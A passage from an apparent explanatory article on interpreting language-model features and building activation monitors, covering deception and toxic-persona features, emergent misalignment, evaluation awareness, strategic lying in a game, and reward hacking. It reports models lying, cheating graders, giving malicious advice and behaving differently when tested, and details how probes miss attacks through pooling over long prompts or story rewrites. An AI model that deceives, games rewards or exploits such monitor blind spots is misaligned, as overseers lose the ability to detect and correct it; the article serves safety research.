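| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

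In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those inputs in place of the general feature. In the largest dictionary, the general feature and the specific ones fired together.

This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in larger dictionaries. But Peng and colleagues allowed 128 features to be active at once in the largest dictionary and only 32 in the 2,048-feature one. When they raised the limit for the smaller dictionaries to match, the dip in the middle disappeared. In both studies, then, too strict a limit on active features makes general features fail to fire. It is less clear that a larger dictionary alone would make them fire again, and nobody has yet repeated Peng and colleagues' test on the token-by-token activations that Chanin and colleagues used.

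A feature that appears in dictionaries trained on different data is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset, so it is worth labelling, but the label may still fail in new settings. The comparison only matches directions, and a labeller could describe a shared direction too narrowly from one dataset and too broadly from another. A cosine of 0.7 also allows the two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. At that angle, a unit vector that doesn't register on one direction at all can still have a component of 0.71 along the other. When Peng and colleagues instead matched features by their activations, which are closer to what a label has to predict, the share that matched was between 22% and 61%.

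Larger dictionaries can also help correct a label that seemed to fit. One feature in a dictionary of size 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about Autobots, the robots from the *Transformers* films. A dictionary of size 131,072 had a separate feature for each. Someone who had labelled the smaller dictionary's feature from mathematics texts would have had no reason to expect it to fire on the other two subjects.

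Sharing is also most likely for common features. The theorem gives no guarantee for rare ones, and it assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, since no method could separate two that always occur together in the training data. All the dictionaries for a given model take the same activations as input, so if a conversation reverses the factuality direction, every dictionary that contains that direction would give the same wrong answer.

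## Writing a label for a safety-relevant feature

A poor label does little harm for a coffee feature, but people may use a feature labelled "deception" to decide whether a model is safe to release. Labels like this are also harder to check. Anyone can see whether a text mentions coffee, but "deception" could refer to a text's subject, to a statement in the text, or to what the model itself is doing.

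### Three readings of "deception"

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) described features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to lying, power-seeking, flattery of users, bias, security flaws in code, and dangerous or criminal content. The researchers warned against reading too much into the existence of these features, because a model can know about lies, or be able to lie, without actually lying.

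Suppose a feature's top examples all relate to lies. At least three labels would fit, and the invented inputs in this table would distinguish them.

| Input | "Text about lying" | "Someone is lying" | "The model is lying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encyclopaedia article on perjury | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| A story whose witness misdescribes what she saw, with no word for lying | Silent | Fires | Silent |
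| The model has read that a product is faulty and tells a customer that it works | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| The model repeats a common misconception that it learned in training | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Top examples from web text would mostly resemble the first two rows, because the web contains many lies told by people but few told by the model. Even a feature that fires whenever the model lies may not help produce the lie, since it could be responding to a false statement the model has already written.

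Anthropic met this ambiguity in a "fraud/deception" feature, which it describes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model. The feature's top examples were about scams, often by someone with a false identity, and its direction promoted words such as "fake" and "disguise". But it also fired when users asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. In another prompt, which told the model to make people think they were dealing with a real human, the feature was active from the opening request for empathetic, professional emails, before anything deceptive had come up.

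Anthropic suggests that the model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive so that it could refuse, or that it may have regarded the role-play as deceptive. The feature could also represent taking on an identity that isn't one's own, as both impostors and actors do, but some of the top examples involved no false identity, which counts against this explanation. Texts about stage actors and about falsified accounts would test it better than more examples of scams.

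In another case from the same system card, an early version of the model searched the web during a test and received invented news reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team. It wrote an ordinary summary of interpretability research that left out the reports. A feature for ignoring prompt injections (instructions or claims planted in material that a model reads) was active, and so was one labelled "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic concluded that the model had identified the reports as an attack and internally treated its silence about them as concealment.

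The second label can't establish this by itself, since it would also fit a feature for tight-lipped characters in novels. Anthropic got further evidence by asking the model to continue the transcript as an outside analyst would. In 12 of 30 such analyses, the model mentioned that the response could count as uncooperative or deceptive. This shows that the model can recognise the omission as deceptive when it reads the transcript. It is less certain whether the model also recognised this when it wrote the answer.

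### How OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested one safety-related feature in unusually many ways. They were studying why narrow training can have broad effects. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment.

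Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each domain. They trained other copies on correct answers for comparison. They then asked 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a grader counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One copy trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

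To see what had changed inside the models, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, before its training as an assistant. They ranked the features by how much their average activation on the 44 questions rose after training on incorrect answers, and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they looked for the highest steering strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. The feature that caused the most misalignment within that limit is called #10, for its place in the ranking, or the "toxic persona".

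They chose the feature for its effect on those 44 questions, so that effect is weak evidence for the label. The evidence from other texts and prompts is more independent.

### Which label each test supports

In public web text, the feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The published examples include German wartime airmen laughing about the houses they had shot at, and a newspaper report on prizes for the year's most sexist remarks. The newspaper was only reporting the remarks, so these examples support the label "text that quotes or imitates offensive speech" at least as well as "toxic persona". The most active tokens were often not the offensive ones, which suggests that the feature responds to the passage as a whole.

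In conversations with chatbots, the feature was most active on passages users had marked as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. One jailbreak was a request for a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law.

Many jailbreaks give the assistant a new persona, but others disguise a harmful request, for example as historical research. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and used a language model to identify the persona jailbreaks. The feature's highest activation in each prompt distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result is more informative because both groups of prompts are attempts to get around the model's safety training. It supports a label such as "instructions to play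 a transgressive character".

However, part of the difference could come from prompt length. The language model had to look for personas "described in detail", and detailed descriptions tend to be long. If every token had a 0.1% chance of a high activation regardless of content, a prompt of 100 tokens would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time. The comparison also lacked harmless characters, such as a patient teacher or a cheerful pirate. Without them, we can't tell how much the feature responds to personas and how much it responds to harm.

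Steering provides evidence about the feature's effects. With the feature added, the original GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character, and one answer included a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. The model recommended illegal acts more often but didn't make more factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Subtracting the toxic persona direction from misaligned copies made them less misaligned. For these questions, "makes the assistant answer like a villain" describes the effect well, while "makes the assistant give bad advice" would be too broad.

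Adding the direction also made the answers in every incorrect-advice dataset more probable, and those in almost all the correct-advice datasets less probable. This result and the previous one can both hold, because a wrong answer can rise from a probability of 1% to 5% and still rarely appear in what the model writes. The shift in probabilities also helps explain emergent misalignment. If strengthening the feature makes the incorrect training answers more probable, training on those answers will tend to strengthen the feature, along with the rest of the villain's behaviour.

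Finally, the change in the feature's average activation perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones in the main comparison. Any one of the 44 questions was enough to tell them apart accurately, although unrelated instructions worked less well. This supports the claim that the feature is more active in models made misaligned by training on bad synthetic answers, but it doesn't show that the feature can pick out individual bad answers.

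The label comes from examples where the feature activates strongly, but the average can also reflect weak activations. An average of 0.1 over 100 tokens could come from one token at 10 or from all 100 at 0.1. The label would be more likely to apply in the first case.

### Early warnings and misses

When 5% of the training examples were wrong, the feature's activation increased substantially while the misalignment score stayed at 0%. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Copies of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored 0% but had higher activation than copies trained not to cheat. The copies trained to cheat did worse on separate tests of deception and of willingness to sabotage human oversight.

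Wang and colleagues see these results as a possible early warning, and the separate tests support that view for the cheating models. In the models with 5% bad data, though, the feature may be responding to bad training data whether or not that data would ever cause misalignment. The feature can also remain elevated after later training. A copy misaligned by insecure code had a misalignment score of only 0.5% after 35 steps of training on correct health advice, but the feature did not return to its original level. Someone who took high activation to mean "misaligned" would flag this model, and it isn't clear whether that would be a false alarm or reveal a remaining problem.

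The toxic persona feature can also miss bad behaviour. Training GPT-4o on some human-written datasets made its answers both incoherent and misaligned, but the feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues think a different process was responsible, because misalignment was negligible in the models that remained coherent. Steering with a separate feature labelled "deception" increased "tool deception", in which a model confidently answers questions that require tools it doesn't have, but steering with the toxic persona feature did not. Low activation of the toxic persona feature is therefore weak evidence about whether a model deceives people in ordinary ways, without acting like a villain.

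In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

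They then traced the features that had these effects to documents in a sample of one million web pages from an open training collection. The retrieved pages repeatedly involved villains, domination and harmful agency, so persona features are probably not unique to GPT-4o. The pages also suggest that "villain" is a better label than "offensive speech", since a character can dominate others without using offensive language. But these features come from other models, so they are only indirect evidence about #10.

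### Features related to evaluation awareness

Anthropic used a similar comparison between versions of a model to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test will overstate its safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct, such as falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. Researchers compared each feature's average activation in an early version of the model with its average in the final version.

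A language model wrote most of the labels in the dictionary, but people labelled the four features that interested them most among those that increased. They chose "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety", based on activating examples and the tokens that each direction promotes. For the first feature, those tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

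None of the four labels mentions evaluations. The researchers inferred the connection from where the features fired. But the scenarios also contain hidden payments and opportunities for falsifying records, so a feature that promotes "fraud" could be responding to the fraud in the story, not to signs that the story is made up. Testing the feature on an obviously artificial but innocent scenario and on a real document about fraud would help distinguish these explanations.

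The lists of features whose activation increased most are also a reason for caution. They include features for word fragments and colons in data files. In the financial crime scenarios, the feature that increased most was labelled as sexual role-play. Either this feature has a broader meaning than its label, perhaps role-play in general, or an increase in activation is a poor guide to what matters in a scenario.

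To find out what the four features did, the researchers inhibited them by steering against them at every token. In the same way, they inhibited six other features, for concepts like fantasy and living in a simulation, and four directions built from contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80% of 100 scenarios that it seemed to be in a test, and it never took the misaligned action. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made it mention a test significantly less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% at most and was 0–5% for most directions. Ten random features of the same strength reduced mentions of a test less and caused no misaligned actions.

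The controls make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect, but they are less useful for ranking the 14 directions. A direction with a true misaligned-action rate of 2% would cause no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios about 13% of the time. The random features also matched only the SAE features in strength, not the four directions built from prompts.

The effect also depended on the scenario. Inhibition led to one or a few misaligned actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and to none in the scenarios about financial crime. The effect was clearer in longer conversations where another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. With "fake or suspicious content" inhibited, Claude used data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy.

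The model may have behaved worse because it no longer treated the situation as a possible test, or because the feature supports caution about anything that looks improper. Anthropic considers a similar possibility, that the directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thinks it less likely because neither the features' examples nor the contrasting prompts refer to good or bad conduct. For the features, however, that argument relies on much the same evidence as the labels.

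Another test used the features' activations without steering. Anthropic took ten responses from the early version of the model to each of the 100 scenarios. The activations were moderately good at identifying responses that mentioned a test, but only weakly predicted which of the other responses were misaligned. Most of the variation in behaviour must therefore have had other causes.

In Claude Opus 4.5, the effects of random features were closer to those of the chosen ones. Inhibiting evaluation-related directions modestly increased misaligned behaviour in the provoked conversations, but inhibiting random features also increased it, though by less. On tests of flattery and of cooperation in deceiving a user, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen ones did, and some of the chosen directions improved the model's behaviour. The blackmail scenarios were the only tests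 where some chosen directions slightly increased misaligned actions and random features did not. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness affected this model's behaviour less than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although the two sets of experiments differed.

A label should distinguish recognising a test from acting on it. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card (2026), Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. A feature in such a model could deserve the label "recognises a test" and still be of little use for predicting misconduct.

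For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic combined the two in one score. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The judge gave 43% of transcripts a 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour. Even if the judge was right that awareness played a part in a choice, readers can't tell whether the model would have behaved better or worse without it.

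### One description per mode

Another option is to use separate phrases for the different things a feature does. In a November 2026 study of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues allowed each neuron to have several modes and grouped its activations by how the network produces and uses them.

For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result, and called this a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into modes, each with its own computational role. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way. In the invented two-unit network from the first section, the feature would have one mode in which it drives A and another in which it drives B. A pointer-like feature might need only one mode, described by its operation.

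Most of the neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. The rest had only a few important modes. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Unlike the activations of a ReLU unit, these can be strongly negative, so a label also has to specify which end of the range it describes.

Besides the input-synthesis test, Tigges and colleagues tested the AI agents' neuron descriptions in several other ways. In one test, a language model used a description to judge whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text, but that comparison is easy for the same reason that the broad label "stop" did well against random sentences.

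A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active. Replacing the real values with the predicted ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This is better evidence because it gives more weight to predictions where the model depends on the neuron.

One neuron in the study is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A labeller could easily overlook such a mode. Suppose it accounted for 1% of the neuron's strong activations. Ten examples drawn at random from these would include no tornadoes about 90% of the time, and a labeller would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The label "Colorado" would still be right for 99% of the strong activations, but for a safety-relevant feature, the missing 1% might be the part that matters.

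Separate modes might also show whether the network uses the toxic persona feature in the same way for a newspaper quoting an offensive remark, a user's jailbreak and the assistant's own answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that understanding how their features drive behaviour may require studying circuits. But the evidence that modes are few and easy to describe comes from neurons, and SAE features may not be as orderly.

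### Features that follow the context

A label for a persona or for deception has to describe a stretch of text, but an ordinary SAE learns from each token's activations separately. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that some features stay active across neighbouring tokens. They reserved 20% of the features for high-level content such as topic and intent, and left the rest free to represent individual words and grammar.

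An extra penalty applies only to the high-level features. It is low when their values at one token resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those from other texts. For text i, half of the penalty is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ),

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the high-level features at a token of text i and at the earlier token of text j. The other half makes the same comparison starting from the earlier token.

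Suppose there are two texts, and the similarity is 1 within a text and 0 between texts. This half of the penalty is then −log(e / (e + 1)) ≈ 0.31. If the high-level features were the same everywhere, all the similarities would be 1 and this half would rise to −log(1/2) ≈ 0.69. So the SAE can't do well just by keeping the same features on all the time.

Bhalla and colleagues tried the method on a text that joined passages from Newton's *Principia* in Latin, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita in English. The most active features changed at the boundaries between passages, while those of a comparison SAE changed at almost every token. In Pythia-160M, the high-level features also grouped tokens by subject and by the question they came from.

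Features like these may be easier to label by situation. But the training rewards steady activation, so a feature's steadiness doesn't show that the model represents the situation as steadily. A slowly changing feature could also be hard to use for locating a single lie in an otherwise honest answer. The training also doesn't separate a conversation about lying from one in which the model lies. This training may not be needed to find context features, since many of Wang and colleagues' persona features already responded to long passages.

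### A label for the persona feature

A fuller label can separate evidence about what activates the feature from evidence about its effects. It should also give the range of activation strengths that the description covers. For example, the best-known feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is named for the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

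For the toxic persona feature, "speech or instructions involving a harmful character" is a safer short name than "misalignment" because it stays close to the texts that activate the feature and doesn't imply that the model has adopted the character. The rest of the evidence can go in a table that later researchers can correct or extend.

| Entry | Feature #10 in GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| What activates it | Quotes from morally questionable characters, prompts that give the assistant a transgressive persona, and passages that users mark as offensive |
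| On which data | Public web text, chatbot conversations, 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions |
| Activation range | The strongest examples in text and the highest value in each jailbreak prompt; comparisons between models use averages over all tokens; no description of weak activations |
| Effect in the original GPT-4o | Villainous answers to the 44 questions and more illegal recommendations, but no more factual errors and no increase in tool deception |
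| Effect in misaligned copies | Less misalignment when researchers subtract the direction |
| Increases without measured misalignment | Models trained on 5% bad data and models trained to cheat on programming tests |
| Known misses | Incoherent, misaligned models trained on human-written data |
| Tests still to do | Harmless personas, neutral reports of cruelty, jailbreaks matched for length, weak activations, and false alarms in ordinary use |

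## Relying on feature labels in monitoring

The tests still missing for the toxic persona feature include a count of its false alarms in ordinary use. Such a count matters once someone builds a monitor on a feature, because people then look only at the conversations it flags. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic wants monitors that read activations now. Developers can also monitor a model through its answers and written reasoning, but more capable models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations could catch what the text leaves out, if its builders are right about what the activations mean.

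### From a feature to an alert

The builder starts by choosing a direction to read. This can be an SAE feature with a suitable label, or a probe trained on examples with and without the unwanted behaviour. Either one gives a number for every token, and the builder has to pool these numbers into one score for the whole transcript. The simplest way is to average them. For a linear probe with weights w, reading the activation vectors x₁ to xₙ, the score is

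s = b + (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ,

where b is a constant. The monitor raises an alert if s is above a chosen threshold. An alert might block the answer, pause a training run, or send the transcript to a slower and more reliable check.

Operators usually don't look further at a transcript that triggers no alert, so they are in effect treating the lack of an alert as a sign of safety. A missed case does at least as much harm as it would have without a monitor, and possibly more if people have dropped other precautions.

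Suppose a company monitors 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The monitor fires on 90% of the bad ones and 0.1% of the benign ones. Then the company starts serving a new kind of customer, and these rates change to 40% and 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Bad transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 10 |
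| After the change | 40 | about 10,000 | 0.4% | 60 |

Even the better version produces 11 false alerts for every true one, because benign transcripts are so much more common. After the change, the staff who read alerts would notice about nine times as many, but they would have no such sign of the extra misses. If they read 1,000 random transcripts that raised no alert, they would have only about a 6% chance of finding any of the 60 misses.

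Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alert. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose the threshold that gave the lowest value of

50 × (false alert rate on ordinary prompts) + 5 × (miss rate on attacks)

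on a validation set. This seems to treat false alerts as ten times as important as misses, but the two rates have very different denominators. In the invented example, one more false alert adds 50 / 999,900 ≈ 0.00005 to the sum, while one more miss adds 5 / 100 = 0.05. So a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alerts. If bad transcripts were ten times as common, it would count as much as about 100.

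### SAE features and probes for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features make good detectors of harmful intent in prompts. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar data than a probe, which can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones.

They trained detectors on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and wrapped some prompts in instructions that made them innocent, such as a request to count the words in the text. The test on new data used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new innocent wrappers, including one that asked the model to repeat the text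 in capitals.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single feature from the public SAEs did much worse and couldn't separate even the training prompts properly. Combinations of about 20 features separated the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but did clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap to the probe.

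The SAE caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained another probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which includes every feature. This probe did only 0.002 worse than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 worse on the new ones. A builder who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this loss.

If anything, this comparison favored features as monitors, because Smith and colleagues chose the features for how well they separated the training prompts, not for their labels. Someone who picked a feature by its label alone would probably have done worse. This selection method also means that the experiment provides little evidence about whether the labels were right. People may find "harmful intent" a useful category even if the model represents it only as a mixture of many other things.

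In a comment on the results, the researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have produced better detectors, because nothing guarantees that a classifier built from a few sensible concepts generalises better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which to include. His objection concerns what the result shows about SAEs in general, and the probe would still have been the better monitor for harmful intent.

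Feature labels helped build the probe. One of the features that best separated an early version of the data seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other differences in format before the comparison, so the probe benefited from the SAE too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws in a dataset about as well, and that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary detectors brings no consistent improvement.

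Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, objects that most tests of this kind use clean labels and nearly the same kind of data for training and testing, which may understate how useful SAEs are in practice. The DeepMind team deliberately tested on different data, but the probe's near-perfect score suggests that the change was not very demanding. The team has since given SAEs lower priority, partly because of these results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes the team's wider move from reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems.

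A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 can still produce many false alerts. Suppose 0.1% of benign transcripts score higher than every bad one and the rest score lower than every bad one. The AUROC is then 0.999, but any threshold low enough to catch a single bad transcript also produces about 1,000 false alerts per million benign transcripts. Probes also don't always transfer this well, as Heindrich and colleagues found with answerability.

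### Deception features during strategic lies

A label is most tempting to rely on when it names what the monitor is meant to catch. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled as deception fire when a model lies to win a game. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. The model is given an invented record of the game up to the sixth round and told that it is the secret leader of the Fascists. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but the incoming president can pardon a liar, so claiming to be a Liberal can still help the model win.

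All 38 models tested lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the study shows that such lies are easy to produce but doesn't measure how often each model tells them. Models also lied in versions without political parties, including one about snails and slugs.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at public SAE features for a Gemma 2 model. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. A monitor using the four deception features would therefore have missed most of these lies, though its operator might have expected them to be the easiest cases to catch.

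These features' failure to fire is less surprising if their labels mean only "text about lying", because a player who says "I am a Liberal" uses no words about deceit. Feature absorption could also leave gaps, if a more specific feature fires in place of the general one. The secrecy feature may not be a good replacement, because the game gives the model a secret role whether or not it lies. The feature might fire just as strongly when the model admits to being the leader. Using it to monitor for lying therefore requires a comparison with honest players in the same role.

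The researchers also tried to prevent the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception. Even with a feature at its lowest setting, the model falsely claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. The same tool worked for simpler subjects. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas. The failure to prevent the lies is weaker evidence against using the features in a monitor, because a feature can indicate a behaviour without causing it. But it does suggest that these labels don't describe what produces the lies.

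DeLeeuw and colleagues had better results in a second experiment. They used 149 prompts to tempt a version of Llama 70B to trade on inside information, and sorted the answers by whether the model made the trade. They averaged each SAE feature's activations separately for trades and refusals, then looked for the features whose averages differed most. The two groups of answers formed visibly separate clusters, even with an SAE whose features had no labels.

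But for the SAE that had labels, the features that differed most included "quantity fields in structured data", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". An answer that makes a trade contains an order and a quantity, and most refusals don't. The features could separate the groups even if they are unrelated to deception, and they might fire just as strongly on a legal trade.

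### Moving from short prompts to long ones

A probe trained directly on the unwanted behaviour removes the need to infer that behaviour from a feature's label, but it can still fail when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues studied a change in prompt length. They trained probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

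Pooling token scores into one score per prompt makes detection depend on prompt length. If each token of a 100-token attack scores 5 and every other token scores −1, the average over a 200-token prompt is 2, and a threshold of 0 catches the attack. Over a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.999, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest token score would catch the attack at any length, but long prompts then reach high scores by chance more often, as may have happened in the toxic persona comparison. Even if only one harmless token in a million scores too high, a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance of a false alert.

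Both problems appeared in practice. The table gives error rates in percent for detectors that differ mainly in how they pool tokens. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token. The windowed version computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

| Detector | False alerts, short | False alerts, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
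| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 |
| Highest single tokens, 20 learned scores | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe in windows | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 |

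The ordinary attention probe looks like one of the best choices on short prompts, but on long ones it misses nearly nine in ten attacks. Its rate of false alerts also falls to zero, so an operator who watched only the alerts might think the probe had improved. The long attacks were different requests from the short ones, so length may not explain every difference between the columns. But the probes' errors changed in opposite directions depending on how they pooled the tokens, as we would expect from the invented numbers.

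An SAE feature used as a monitor would also need pooling, and its label doesn't specify how to do it. The labels usually come from excerpts of a few dozen tokens.

The windowed probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, handled changes in length well but other changes less well. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks. Checking every prompt with a language model is expensive, so the researchers relied on the probe alone when its score was very low or very high and used Flash for the rest. This combination sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

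This arrangement removes false alerts and settles borderline cases well. It can't help with attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because they never reach Flash. The average-based probe would probably have scored most long attacks this way. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in its public versions of Gemini, which shows that activation monitors are practical. However, Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

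### Reward hacking

The most encouraging recent results concern reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent might find the answer key or exploit a bug in the program that grades it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, hacked in 50% to 96% of attempts on three common agent benchmarks. Its definition of hacking is fairly broad and includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions say to solve the problem independently.

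To find a signal for this, the researchers wrote simple artificial examples of code and took the difference in means,

d = (average activation with hacking) − (average activation without hacking).

If the two averages were (3, 2) and (1, 2), d would be (2, 0), and the second entry would not affect the monitor. The internet texts that most strongly activated the real direction were about the same idea. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests but not in normal use, and another described a program that hid information in images to cheat.

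Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning. If a direction found using artificial code snippets also works on agents' long attempts at real tasks, it has passed a much harder test of transfer than the usual one on similar examples. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, so buyers should ask for error rates on their own tasks.

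The internet texts support the label "text about gaming a measure" as well as they support "hacking by the model", so they can't show that the direction stands for the second. Stories about lies likewise supported several labels for deception. The monitor's results on agents are better evidence. One could separate the two labels by running the monitor on an agent that honestly repairs a faulty grading program, since that agent also has to reason about how someone might cheat.

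Reward hacking is also unusually easy to monitor for because it is so common. Suppose a monitor fires on 90% of hacks and 1% of honest attempts. If 500 of 1,000 attempts are hacks, it gives 450 true alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of 99%. If only one transcript in 10,000 were bad, its precision would be 0.9%. A monitor that is good enough to find faulty tasks during training could therefore be nearly useless for finding rare misconduct by a released model.

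*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* also found that activations distinguish hacking from benign behaviour in several model families, often early in the model's reasoning. Such early detection could give an operator time to stop a hack.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) examines whether a monitor still works after the model changes. Qu built a monitor from how an early version of a coding model's activations change over the course of a text, without training it on any model-written hacks. After further training made the model hack more, the unchanged monitor still detected the hacks and where in the text they occurred. This is encouraging for monitors that must keep working after an update, but the result covers only one kind of behaviour, and the monitor follows patterns over time instead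 of a single labelled feature.

### Describing each activation afresh

All of these monitors use a fixed signal, whose meaning has to stay the same across transcripts. An alternative is to describe each activation separately, when it occurs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced a method for this that uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

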